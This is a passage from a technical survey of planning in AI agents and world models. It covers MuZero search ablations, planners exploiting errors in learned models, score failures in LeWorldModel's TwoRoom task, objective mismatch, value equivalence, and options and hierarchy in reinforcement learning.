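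Thirty people played for five sessions, and their ratings rose by about 90 points. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 points of the gain and fewer oversights for 46, while slightly worse judgement of positions lowered ratings by about 7. In data from 1,000 users of a mobile app, planning depth, attention and judgement all improved with practice. These figures depend on the model being roughly right about how people think, but the model also predicted response times and eye movements, which it had not been fitted to.

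Deeper planning didn't always lead to better play. When van Opheusden and colleagues gave people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, players with more time planned further ahead but did not play measurably better. According to the model, they also overlooked more features of the board, which cancelled out the benefit.

In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) place the study in a long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from pattern recognition or from looking ahead. Some of the disagreement may come from comparing different people. De Groot compared strong players with even stronger ones, all with years of practice, while van Opheusden and colleagues watched beginners learn over several sessions. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* argues that people seeing a game for the first time search even less deeply. It contrasts their reasoning with an expert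 model that searches about five moves ahead.

### What planning did for MuZero

Unlike a chess engine, MuZero has to learn how its environment behaves. Hamrick and colleagues tested which uses of planning mattered by removing them from MuZero on eight tasks. The tasks were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pacman with changing mazes, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and controlling a simulated two-link pendulum (Acrobot), a running cheetah and a standing humanoid.

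MuZero uses tree search to find better actions for its policy to imitate, to choose actions while gathering training data, and to choose actions at test time. The table shows median scores, scaled so that an untrained policy scores 0% and the full program scores 100%.

| Use of tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None beyond one step of lookahead in training | 46.7% |
| Only to choose actions while gathering data | 66.7% |
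| Only to improve the policy's training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these, but no search at test time | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and search at test time | 100% |

Most of the benefit came during training. Once the policy had learned from search, it could usually act well without searching at test time, except in Acrobot and Go, where test-time search remained important.

Changing the maximum search depth made little difference in most tasks, and a depth of two steps was enough for reasonable performance even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper search still helped in Sokoban, Go, Ms. Pacman and Acrobot, but hurt in the simplified Pacman. More simulations during training helped overall, although too many reduced performance in several tasks.

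Hamrick and colleagues ran an oracle test on trained agents, replacing the learned world model with the real simulator. Even with up to 625 simulations per move, the median gain was only about 2 percentage points. Ms. Pacman was an exception, where the score more than doubled, but the simulator also gave the agent access to hidden information, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again. With the learned model, agents using 625 simulations performed 4.7 points worse than they did with their normal number, which was 50 for most of them.

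Performance collapsed when breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn, replaced Monte Carlo tree search. This happened even with the real simulator, so errors in the world model could not have been the cause. The value function had been trained mostly on states that the policy tends to visit. Breadth-first search also considered actions that the policy would almost never choose, and relied on bad estimates of their value.

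To test generalisation, the researchers trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 Pacman mazes and then moved them to new ones. Planning with the learned model raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, after which they fell sharply. Planning with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but the agents' scores levelled off well below those of agents trained directly on the new task, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

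Hamrick and colleagues concluded that in difficult environments, search is ineffective without a good policy or value function to guide it. If the policy and value function do generalise, it is unclear whether the agent needs a world model in such environments. Their evidence comes from agents that each learned a single task, mostly in predictable environments, and they warned that popular benchmarks may require less reasoning than they appear to. Still, neither a perfect simulator nor a larger search helped most trained agents much, which counts against the simple views that the bottleneck is just the world model or just the planning algorithm.

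### When searching harder makes a plan worse

Extra search can do harm through model exploitation. For example, a delivery robot's planner might sample routes at random and choose the one its world model scores highest. One route in ten actually reaches the goal. One in a thousand crosses a wall that the model wrongly predicts the robot can drive through, and because such a route looks like a shortcut, it always gets the best score. The more routes the planner samples, the more likely it is to find one of these and choose it.

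| Routes considered | Chance of including a false shortcut | Chance that the chosen route works |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 64% |
| 50 | 5% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | almost 0% |

The world model is equally accurate in every row. A small search rarely reaches the error, but a large search almost always does, and the planner then ranks the false route above all the good ones.

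Larger searches don't always have this effect. If the model's errors are modest and similar in size for all plans, the best-looking plan is usually still a good one, although its predicted score will be too high. The search can pick a bad plan when the model greatly overestimates a few of them. A wide search is likely to find such plans because it takes the model further from its training data.

A planner that follows gradients can find these errors faster than one that samples at random, because the gradient shows how to change a plan to improve its predicted result. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this on models that predict from images in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*. They used the gradient to make tiny changes to states far from the goal. The model then predicted that the agent would reach the goal in a single step, whatever the original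 state. Researchers had already found that similarly tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it.

### Better search with the same world model

Psenka and colleagues, who include LeCun, designed the GRASP planner to use gradients without exploiting the model in this way. An ordinary gradient-based planner rolls the model forward from the start and adjusts all the actions to bring the last state closer to the goal. Over a long rollout, the gradients become unstable. GRASP instead optimises the intermediate states $s_t$ along with the actions $a_t$, starting from this measure of inconsistency:

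$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left\| F(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1} \right\|^2$$

$F$ is the world model, and the first and last states are fixed at the start and the goal. The initial path may be impossible, for example if it goes through a wall. The planner reduces the mismatch between each state and the model's prediction from the previous state. It adds random noise to the states to escape dead ends and occasionally refines the actions with an ordinary rollout.

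GRASP ignores the gradient with respect to the model's input states to prevent the planner from making tiny, misleading changes to them. It adds a term that rewards predictions close to the goal, so that the actions are still optimized toward it. Restoring the input gradients reduced success from 59.0% to 46.6% on Push-T, a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position.

The table gives success rates on Push-T as the planning horizon grows, with the same world model throughout.

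| Planning horizon | Cross-entropy method | Ordinary gradient descent | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4% | 51.0% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 30.2% | 37.6% | 43.4% |
| 60 | 7.2% | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 70 | 7.8% | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 80 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10.4% |

GRASP succeeded no more often than the cross-entropy method at horizons of 30 or less. It succeeded more often on longer plans, but still failed about nine times in ten at a horizon of 80.

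Psenka and colleagues measured success inside the learned world model, not in the real environment. Prediction errors therefore can't explain why the success rates fall, so the decline is good evidence that the planners struggle to search over long horizons. But a plan that exploited an error in the model would also count as a success, so the success rates don't measure how many plans would work in the real environment.

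Gao and colleagues tested their plans in the actual task environments. They started with a learned world model and the cross-entropy method, then either replaced the model's predictions with the true dynamics or kept the learned model and added an "intuition model" trained on demonstrations. The intuition model finds a past demonstration with a similar start and goal, centres the first samples on its actions, and helps score candidate plans.

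| Task | Learned world model | True dynamics | Learned world model plus intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room (reach a goal through a doorway) | 87.7% | 85.5% | 99.2% |
| OGBench-Cube (push a block to a target) | 66.2% | 76.8% | 94.7% |

Perfect predictions gave no improvement on the first task and about 11 points on the second. On the block task, starting the search from a demonstration raised success to 88.3%, even without using the intuition model for scoring. That gain was twice the gain from perfect predictions. Extending the search from 30 rounds to 60 did not close the gap, so the quality of the candidates limited the planner more than their number.

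This is strong evidence for those two tasks, but the intuition model adds knowledge from successful demonstrations that the original planner lacked. It also gave little benefit elsewhere. Success rose by 2.8 points on Push-T, and on Reacher, which involves moving a jointed arm to a target, starting from demonstrations reduced success from 83.2% to 64.8%. The full system detects such cases in advance and switches the intuition model off. Gao and colleagues did not report combining true dynamics with the intuition model, so it is unclear from their experiment how much the two improvements would achieve together.

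*Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in replacing search with a controller trained to choose actions directly from the current state and the goal, using an unchanged world model. An early version could recover the action between two neighbouring states almost perfectly, but it planned poorly when it had to follow a straight line through the model's internal states from start to goal, so the hard part was finding a valid path between distant states.

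Gao and colleagues attribute the failures with true dynamics to search because, in 213 of the 226 failed episodes, neither of the two sets of samples they recorded contained a candidate that reached the goal. When there was one, the score nearly always ranked such a candidate first. But the score also determines which samples the cross-entropy method keeps in each round, and therefore where it samples next. Psenka and colleagues show that a successful plan often has to move away from the goal before reaching it. If the score penalises that first move, the planner may discard the beginnings of good plans and never generate the rest.

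## Scoring: how a planner judges imagined futures

A planner rarely imagines a task to the end. The driver in the first section looked perhaps ten seconds ahead on a forty-minute trip. When an imagined future stops short of the goal, the planner has to give a numerical score to the state where it stops.

If the goal is a particular state, such as a picture of a block in its target position, the planner can measure how far the last imagined state is from the goal. If the task has rewards, the planner can add up the imagined rewards and use a value function to estimate the rewards beyond that point. A simple distance needs no further training, but it can mislead. A robot one metre from its charger may need eighty steps to reach it if a locked glass door is in the way. An accurate value function would account for the door, but the agent has to learn that function first.

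### Looking further to make up for a bad score

Suppose a planner has an exact world model, always finds the best $H$-step plan, and scores the last state with a value function that is wrong by at most $\epsilon$. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018), a paper on robot control, shows that the planner loses at most this much value compared with the best policy:

$$\frac{2\gamma^H\epsilon}{1-\gamma^H}$$

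The planner may overrate the plan it picks by $\epsilon$ and underrate the best plan by $\epsilon$, which gives the factor of 2. Discounting multiplies both errors by $\gamma^H$ because they concern rewards at least $H$ steps away. The denominator accounts for the total loss from all later plans.

The proof assumes that the agent carries out all $H$ steps before it plans again. If the agent replans after every step, as in most model predictive control, errors in the score can affect every action. For this case, the paper's bound for one-step lookahead implies a weaker guarantee, $2\gamma^H\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Frequent replanning often helps in practice because it corrects prediction errors, but an exact model doesn't make these errors.

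The table shows the largest possible loss for a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, so no value exceeds 100.

| Planning horizon | $\epsilon=5$, whole plan carried out | $\epsilon=1$, whole plan carried out | $\epsilon=1$, replanning every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 198 | 198 |
| 10 | 95 | 19 | 181 |
| 50 | 15 | 3.1 | 121 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 73 |
| 500 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.3 |

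Entries above 100 provide no guarantee. With one-step lookahead, even a value function whose error never exceeds 1% of the range could lead to an arbitrarily bad policy. For an agent that carries out whole plans of 10 steps with $\epsilon=5$, making the value function five times as accurate lowers the bound from 95 to 19. Extending the horizon to 50 steps instead lowers it to 15.

These are worst cases. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that with finitely many states and actions, a long enough lookahead gives an optimal policy however bad the value function is. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* also tested the combination on a simulated humanoid that had to stand up from the floor. With a short horizon and no value function, the planner could make it sit up but not stand. With a learned value function and a 64-step horizon, the humanoid stood up even when the planner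 ignored all rewards along the way. The same value function worked poorly with one-step lookahead.

A longer horizon has drawbacks when the model and the search are imperfect. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) analysed errors in the model, the search and the value function together. In the version in *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025), the loss is at most $2/(1-\gamma^H)$ times the sum of three terms. The first is the loss from the model's one-step error, which compounds over the rollout. The second is half the amount by which the search falls short of the best plan. The third is the value function's error, multiplied by $\gamma^H$ as before. Looking further ahead shrinks the third term, but it gives prediction errors more steps to build up and makes the search harder.

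### A score that stops rising

Lucas Maes, LeCun and three colleagues released a world model called LeWorldModel in 2026. Later that year, an attempt to reproduce it revealed a planning failure, and a follow-up study traced the failure to the score used to rank plans. The model's encoder turns each image into an embedding, a list of 192 numbers, and its predictor estimates the next embedding from recent embeddings and actions. The planner uses the cross-entropy method and scores each plan by the squared distance between the last imagined embedding and the embedding of a goal image. In the TwoRoom task, a dot has to move around two rooms joined by a door.

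In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the model from the released code and compared three checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights) on 50 episodes per condition. The one-step errors below are relative to a baseline that assumes nothing moves. The planner had 50 steps to reach the nearer goals and 150 for the farther ones.

| Checkpoint | One-step error | Goals 25 steps away | Goals 100 steps away |
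|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 80% |
| Original authors' weights | 0.410 | 84% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 26% |

More accurate checkpoints did better on the nearer goals, but the least accurate one was by far the best on the farther goals. When the planner had only 50 steps to reach those farther goals, the two more accurate checkpoints finished farther from the goal on average than an agent that moved at random. The checkpoints also differed in ways other than accuracy. For example, the early version received one image at a time, while the others received three.

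Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, looked for the cause without retraining any world model. The corrected version still predicted well 75 steps ahead, with an error 19% as large as the baseline's. The planner searched at most 25 steps ahead, so the predictor was unlikely to be the problem.

Singh then compared the distance between embeddings with the true distance for 7,140 pairs of positions and found a correlation of only 0.426. The average distance between embeddings rose from 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart to 20.7 at 100 to 120 units, then fell to 19.9 beyond 150. At long range, a planner could improve its score by moving away from the goal. In 26 of the 37 failures on 100-step goals, the dot finished farther away than it had started.

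The embeddings did contain the dot's position, which a linear readout recovered to within 1.7 units on average. Singh used this readout for one new score, the straight-line distance between decoded positions. For a second score, he trained a small network on pairs of recorded images to predict how many steps separated them. He kept the encoder, predictor and search procedure the same.

| Score | Corrected version, 25 steps | Corrected version, 100 steps | Original weights, 100 steps |
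|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between embeddings | 94% | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 92% | 88% | 70% |
| Predicted number of steps | 98% | 98% | 34% |

Across four checkpoints, planning for distant goals succeeded more often when the original score, embedding distance, matched true distance more closely. The rank correlations between the two distances were 0.87, 0.85, 0.45 and 0.42, and the success rates were 80%, 66%, 26% and 14%, respectively. This could explain why the least accurate predictor planned best, although several training settings also differed between the checkpoints.

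### Near is not the same as reachable

The step-predicting network estimated straight-line distance less accurately than the decoded positions did, but the planner reached more goals with it. Singh attributes this to the planner's need to know how long it takes to reach a place, which depends on walls as well as distance. To test this, he compared pairs of positions in the same room with pairs on opposite sides of the wall, matched for straight-line distance.

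The network predicted about 24% more steps for pairs on opposite sides of the wall than for pairs in the same room. At 40 to 60 units apart, for example, it predicted 45 steps across the wall and 35 within a room. The original score was about 4% lower across the wall, a slight bias in the wrong direction. The distance between decoded positions doesn't account for the wall.

This shows that the network learned something about reachability, but it doesn't show that reachability explains most of the improvement. Decoded positions alone raised success from 26% to 88%, or 44 of 50 episodes. The network solved 49, but 50 episodes are too few to establish that it does better. Even if it solved those same 44 episodes plus five more, a standard paired test would give a p-value of about 0.06.

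The reproduction also found no clear sign that the wall caused the corrected version's failures. In 110 pairs of goals matched for distance, the planner with the original score reached 14.5% of the goals in the same room and 20.9% of those across the wall. In an older checkpoint, embeddings were 1.79 times as far apart across the wall as within a room. LeWorldModel therefore doesn't always ignore walls.

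With the original authors' weights, the step-predicting network reached 34%, compared with 70% for decoded positions. Singh attributes the gap to the planner applying the network to imagined embeddings, when it had been trained on embeddings of real images. With the less accurate original predictor, this mismatch raised the network's average error from 10.4 to 18.0 steps.

Training on imagined embeddings as well reduced the error to 8.2 steps, and the 34% result came after that fix. On Singh's own checkpoint, a network with an error of 12.9 steps had reached 98% of goals, so average error can't be the whole explanation. Singh measured the error on recorded actions, whereas a planner tries many unusual action sequences and may find some where the score is badly wrong. This would be model exploitation, with the planner exploiting errors in the learned score.

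Both studies are by the same independent researcher and cover a single toy environment, with one training seed per checkpoint. On their own, they would be weak evidence about planning in general.

### Other tasks and other groups

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure with 300 start-goal pairs at each distance. The suspected cause is that the embeddings lie on a curved surface, so a straight line between two of them cuts through regions that match no real state. The paper's score is instead the length of the shortest path through a network that links each training embedding to its nearest neighbours.

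On TwoRoom goals 75 steps away, the new score raised the success rate from 27% to 95%. On the farthest goals in three other tasks, it raised the rate by 19 percentage points for a jointed arm, 16 for moving a cube and 15 for pushing a T-shaped block. The new score still beat the original when the real simulator replaced the learned predictor. Letting the planner consider four times as many candidate plans with the original score did not close the gap either, so neither better prediction nor this much extra search made up for the weaker score.

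Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, tested a learned score on four tasks, again without changing the world model. They trained it to rate states reached sooner from a starting state as closer than states reached later. Average success rose from 32.7% to 63.0%. Hierarchical versions of the system, with world models at two, three and four time scales, averaged 53.3%, 61.7% and 49.8%.

A flat planner with a better scoring function therefore did about as well on average as the best hierarchical one. Results differed widely by task, with the three-level system doing better on both navigation tasks and the flat planner doing better on both manipulation tasks. For the cube task, Yu and Ye also shortened the initial planning horizon from four steps to two, so the scoring function was not the only change there.

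The choice of which states to score can matter as much as the scoring method. When Yu and Ye averaged the score over every state in the rollout instead of scoring only the last state, success on the cube task fell from 63.3% to 4.0%. They suggest averaging penalised the steps needed to approach and grasp the cube, which happen before the cube moves closer to its target.

### Accurate models that plan badly

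TwoRoom is an extreme case of a problem already described in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020). Researchers usually train a world model to make accurate predictions and then use it to earn reward. They expect better predictions to bring more reward.

Lambert and colleagues tested whether planners earn more reward with more accurate models, using 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a running cheetah. Reward tended to rise with accuracy on data from expert performances, but showed no clear trend with accuracy on data from across the whole state space. A model can predict thousands of irrelevant situations well and still be wrong about what happens when the pole starts to fall.

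They then adjusted only the last layer of a good cart model, about 1% of its parameters, to reduce the reward without reducing the model's accuracy on test data. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the accuracy slightly improved. The planner had the right reward function, but the model's predictions were at fault. In TwoRoom, the problem was the score rather than the predictions, which were good. The usual accuracy measure would not have revealed either problem.

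One remedy is to train the model on what the planner will use. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and functions $v$, if both give the same answer in every state for

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r+\gamma\,v(s')\,\right]$$

A planner uses the Bellman update to work out values. Suppose a delivery robot calls a lift, and either of two equally useful lifts arrives with equal probability. A model that always predicts the left one is wrong half the time but still gets every value right. Under the simulation lemma, this would count as a large transition error, although it is harmless.

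The model would fail if the robot later had to collect a parcel from the left lift. Grimm and colleagues show that as the set of policies and functions grows, fewer models remain value equivalent to the real environment, until only the true model is left. In a world with ten states, two actions and known rewards, a full transition model has 180 free parameters. If the model must be right for two suitably different policies and five independent functions, at most 100 parameters remain free, and with ten functions none do. A model can therefore leave out a great deal if the agent has a narrow set of tasks, but not if the agent must handle any task.

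Value equivalence matters most when a model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues prove that training such a model to fit observed transitions can fail to find a value-equivalent model, even when the small model could represent one exactly. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which avoids this by learning to predict rewards, values and policies instead of the next image. But *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's model misjudges policies that differ much from the ones that gathered its data, which limits how far planning can improve on those policies.

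### Is a bad score the model's fault?

By the definitions used so far, the world model predicts and the planner scores, so the TwoRoom failure is a planner failure. A world-model researcher could object that the original score is just a distance between embeddings, and that the encoder determines what those distances mean.

Researchers can improve the scoring by changing how the world model's encoder is trained or by learning a separate score for the planner. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) trains the encoder so that distances between embeddings approximate the negative of the value function, and reports better planning than with encoders trained only for prediction. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) leaves LeWorldModel's dynamics unchanged and uses the time between recorded states to learn a separate score. That score can differ by direction, which matters when it is easier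 to knock a block off a table than to put it back.

In TwoRoom, the planner needed an estimate of how many steps separate two distant states. The oracle test by You and colleagues shows that more accurate next-step predictions would not have been enough. LeCun could reasonably describe the estimate as long-range prediction, which he assigns to the coarser levels of a hierarchical world model. A reinforcement learning researcher could call it a value function. If the agent loses one point for every step until it reaches the goal, without discounting, the best possible value of a state is minus the smallest number of steps to the goal.

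A network trained on recordings estimates how long the recorded agent took, which may be far longer than necessary if that agent wandered. The estimate also can't account for a shortcut that no recorded agent used.

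## Temporal abstraction: predicting the outcome of whole courses of action

Temporal abstraction lets a world model predict where a whole course of action will end and what reward it will bring, without predicting every step in between. The planner then treats the course of action as a single choice.

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the standard formal version of this idea. They call such a course of action an option, and it has three parts:

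- the set of states in which the agent can start it;
- a policy, which picks each action while the option runs;
- a stopping condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

A robot's option for opening a door, for example, can start in any state where there is a door. Its policy reaches for the handle, grasps it and turns it, and the option stops when the door is open. An option can also time out. A primitive action counts as an option that always lasts one step, so a planner can mix single moves with longer courses of action.

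To plan with an option, the agent needs a model of what follows from it. Suppose the agent starts option $o$ in state $s$ and the option stops after $k$ steps, where $k$ may vary from one attempt to the next. The first part of the model is the expected reward until the option stops:

$$r^o_s = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma\, r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k\,\right]$$

The second part is a number for each state $s'$ in which the option might stop:

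$$p^o_{ss'} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \,\Pr(o \text{ stops in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps})$$

This is a discounted probability, which gets smaller the longer the option takes. Suppose the delivery robot has an option for going to the lift, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The robot gets there in five steps 80% of the time, and in ten steps the other 20%, when it has to wait for people to pass. The model's entry for the lift is then $0.8 \times 0.9^5 + 0.2 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.54$.

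### The same planner with a different model

With these two quantities, the Bellman equation for the best choice among the available options is

$$V(s) = \max_{o}\left[\,r^o_s + \sum_{s'} p^o_{ss'}\,V(s')\,\right]$$

If every option lasts one step, this is the ordinary Bellman equation for the best policy. Value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, starts with a guess for the value of every state. It then replaces each guess with the right-hand side of the equation, computed from the previous guesses, and repeats. Each pass through all the states is called a sweep. The algorithm works the same way however long the options last, and with any fixed set of options it converges on the best values an agent can achieve with them.

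Temporal abstraction gives the strongest theoretical argument that the world model is the limit and that it lacks hierarchy. When a planner uses a one-step model, its work grows with the number of steps in the task. The same algorithm can solve the same task with much less work if the model's one-step predictions are replaced with predictions for longer courses of action. Since only the model has changed, the model must have been the limit.

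Suppose a robot is in a corridor, 20 steps from its charger, and can move one step forward or back. The charger has a value of 1, there are no other rewards, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Value iteration starts with a value of 0 for each of the 20 positions. After one sweep, the position next to the charger has a value of 0.9, and the others are still at 0. After two sweeps, the position two steps away has a value of 0.81. The charger's value takes 20 sweeps to reach the robot's position, which then has a value of $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$.

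We now add an option that moves the robot five steps forward, or as far as the charger if that is closer. In the option's model, the entry for the position five steps ahead is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. The first sweep gives the right value to every position within five steps of the charger, the second to every position within ten, and the fourth reaches the robot. The answer is the same, because $(0.9^5)^4 = 0.9^{20}$. Each sweep evaluates three choices per position instead of two, but the total falls from 800 evaluations to 240. Working out the option's model from one-step predictions adds 90 more.

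Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the same effect in a grid of four rooms joined by hallway cells, where a third of the agent's moves went in a different direction from the one it chose. In each room, the agent had two options, one for going to each of the room's two hallways. When the goal was in a hallway, planning with single moves spread accurate values by one cell per sweep, while planning with the hallway options gave every cell an accurate value in two sweeps. Each sweep also took less computation, because the planner considered only two options in each cell, usually with two possible outcomes each, instead of four moves with four possible outcomes each.

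When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never reach it, so the planner used both hallway options and single moves. By the fourth sweep, it had nearly correct values everywhere. With single moves alone, only the cells within three steps of the goal would have had any value by then.

Planning with a limited set of options may miss the best plan, but if the option models are correct, the agent will get the value the planner calculated. The agent also doesn't have to finish every option it starts. Sutton and colleagues prove that it does at least as well as planned if it switches options whenever switching looks more valuable than continuing.

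The planner in the four rooms had exact models of both the single moves and the options, so the options saved computation but had no prediction errors to correct. This result therefore doesn't show whether options also make predictions more accurate.

### When one long prediction beats ten short ones

Suppose again that a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and that one mistake ruins the rollout. Ten predictions in a row are all correct $0.99^{10} \approx 90\%$ of the time, so a model that predicts the result of ten steps in a single jump is better if it is right more often than that. If it is right 95% of the time, ten jumps cover 100 steps with a 60% chance of no mistakes, compared with 37% for single steps. If the one-step model were right 99.9% of the time, the jump would have to be right more than about 99% of the time to be better.

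The simulation lemma from the section on prediction leads to a similar conclusion. With a discount factor of 0.99 and perfect reward predictions, value estimates from a one-step model that misplaces 1% of its probability at each prediction can be off by up to 99, compared with up to about 9.5 for a ten-step model with the same error per jump. The ten-step model loses this advantage if it misplaces about 10% of its probability per jump.

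A planner can predict the outcome of a ten-step option almost as accurately as that of a single step, because the option's policy reacts to what happens along the way. This can make the end of the option much more predictable than the path. In the four rooms, each move has a one-in-three chance of going wrong, so a fixed sequence of ten moves goes exactly as intended less than 2% of the time. The hallway option corrects for each slip and keeps heading for the same hallway, so a planner can be fairly sure where the agent will end up without knowing which cells it will pass through.

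This weakens the argument that only the model changed. The agent in the four rooms also gained eight policies that reliably reach their hallways. If those policies got stuck in corners, an accurate model would predict that they get stuck, and it would be of little use for planning.

### Subgoals and the size of the search

Richard Korf made a related argument about tree search in 1987. With four choices per step, a 20-step search has $4^{20}$ leaves, or about $10^{12}$. Suppose the planner has four subgoals, each five steps from the one before, and the last is the final goal. It can then run four searches of $4^5 = 1{,}024$ leaves each, or 4,096 in total.

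The amount of search depends mostly on the longest gap between subgoals. If the four gaps are 2, 2, 2 and 14 steps, the last search alone has about 268 million leaves. That is far fewer than $10^{12}$, but more than 65,000 times as many as with evenly spaced subgoals.

The planner in this calculation uses a one-step model throughout, so the saving doesn't come from better prediction. The planner needs intermediate states to aim for, which could come from a coarse world model, a person, or a rule learned from past solutions. Korf's argument therefore explains why hierarchy helps, but it doesn't show that hierarchy requires a hierarchical world model.

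The argument also assumes that the planner can reach the subgoals one after another without undoing them. Korf (1985) had already shown that this fails for the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube. The obvious subgoals are to put the pieces in place one at a time, but every known method has to disturb pieces that are already in place. Korf proposed searching for and storing sequences of moves that put one more piece in place and restore the others by the end. If a planner treats each sequence as a single choice, no choice undoes an earlier subgoal.

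A coarse plan can also help without providing subgoals. Programs for classical planning, where the rules are known and the outcomes certain, used to search for ways to fill the gaps between the steps of a coarse plan. If they couldn't fill a gap, they looked for a different coarse plan. Most of these programs now search at the detailed level and use the length of the coarse plan as an estimate of the distance to the goal, so the coarse model improves what the previous section called the score.

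### When options slow a planner down

Adding options can also increase the amount of planning, as Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues (2013) report in *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions*, which first appeared in 1998. If value iteration starts with values that are too high, adding options to the single moves never reduces the number of sweeps and may increase it. Each sweep takes the maximum over all the choices, and extra choices cannot lower a maximum, so the values with options are at least as high after every sweep as the values without them. Since both started too high, the values with options are at least as far from the true values.

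In the corridor, for example, suppose value iteration starts with a value of 1 everywhere. In the first sweep, a single step looks better than the five-step option because both lead to states that appear to be worth 1, and the single step is discounted less. The values then fall by only 10% per sweep until they are correct.

| Starting values | Choices in each position | Sweeps | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
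| 0 | Single steps | 20 | 800 |
| 0 | Single steps and the option | 4 | 240 |
| 1 | Single steps | 20 | 800 |
| 1 | Single steps and the option | 20 | 1,200 |
| 1 | The option only | 4 | 80 |

A planner can avoid this problem by starting with low values or by dropping the single steps. It is harder to avoid the computation needed to make the options. Each option needs a good policy and then a model, which Hauskrecht and colleagues compute by solving systems of linear equations. For a room with 25 cells and two exits, that means three systems of 25 equations, or on the order of 47,000 operations. One ordinary sweep over a four-room grid with 104 cells takes about 1,700 operations, so a single option model can take as much computation as 28 sweeps. They warn that making the options may take more computation than solving the original problem.

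This also affects the argument that the planner didn't change. When the agent knows the environment's one-step dynamics, it can calculate an option model's entries from them, and finding the option's policy is itself a planning problem. The long-range entries are then stored results of earlier planning. A supporter of the search view could say that the planner works faster because part of its search has already been done, much as Stockfish had done the searching for the chess transformer.

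Hauskrecht and colleagues suggest reusing options across many related tasks, which spreads out the computation needed to create them. They also replace individual moves with options instead of adding options to the list of moves. Their planner divides the environment into regions, such as rooms, and considers only the states at the borders between them. At each of these states, it chooses among options that take the agent out of a region. This makes the problem much smaller, but the resulting plan may be worse than the best one if the options don't include the right behaviour.

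*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* itself warns that temporal abstraction can increase the complexity of planning if used indiscriminately. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey from 1999, says that options had by then provided little computational advantage except where people could supply good regions and options by hand.

### Exploration

Options can hurt learning too. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a learning agent perfect options for going to each of the four doorways in a four-room grid. It learned more slowly than an agent with no options. Until it first found the goal, every choice looked equally good, so it chose at random. Each time it picked an option, it went to a doorway at least five steps from the goal. With four single moves and four options to choose from, the chance of picking five single moves in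 a row is about 3%, and those moves also have to go in the right direction.

The same options became useful when Jong and colleagues made them unavailable in the room with the goal, or withheld them for the first 20 attempts. The researchers also found that some of the reported benefits of options may come from replaying stored experience, a common way to train an option's policy. In one experiment, an agent that replayed its experience without creating any options improved as much as an agent that used the replay to create them.

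Later systems did much better on harder tasks. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested a simulated four-legged robot on four tasks: walking through a U-shaped corridor, pushing a block out of its way to reach a target, pushing a small block to a target, and doing the same in a maze. In the main hierarchical system, a high-level policy set a new target position every ten steps, and a low-level policy learned to move towards it. Hierarchical agents learned these tasks well, while ordinary agents made almost no progress.

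To find out why, Nachum and colleagues separated the time scale at which the high-level policy learned from the one at which it set targets while gathering experience. For learning, using more than one step at a time was enough, and longer stretches brought no clear benefit. For gathering experience, longer stretches helped somewhat in three of the four tasks. But even a system that set a new target at every step made some progress where ordinary agents failed.

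Nachum and colleagues then trained an ordinary, non-hierarchical agent on the experience that a hierarchical agent had gathered. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent in every task except the U-shaped corridor, provided it learned from rewards added up over a few steps, and three steps worked best. They also designed simpler exploration methods that imitate what a hierarchy does, and ordinary agents using them were competitive with hierarchical ones. They concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy in these tasks came from better exploration.

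These agents learned policies by trial and error and did not plan with a world model, so the experiment doesn't test how much a hierarchical world model helps a planner. A planner with an accurate model doesn't need to explore, but an agent that has to learn its model does, because it can't learn to predict what happens in places it has never reached. Some of the success of future hierarchical world models could therefore come from better exploration, and a comparison with a flat planner would have to give both the same data to rule this out. Nachum and colleagues limit their conclusion to the tasks they studied.

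### How hard it is to find good options

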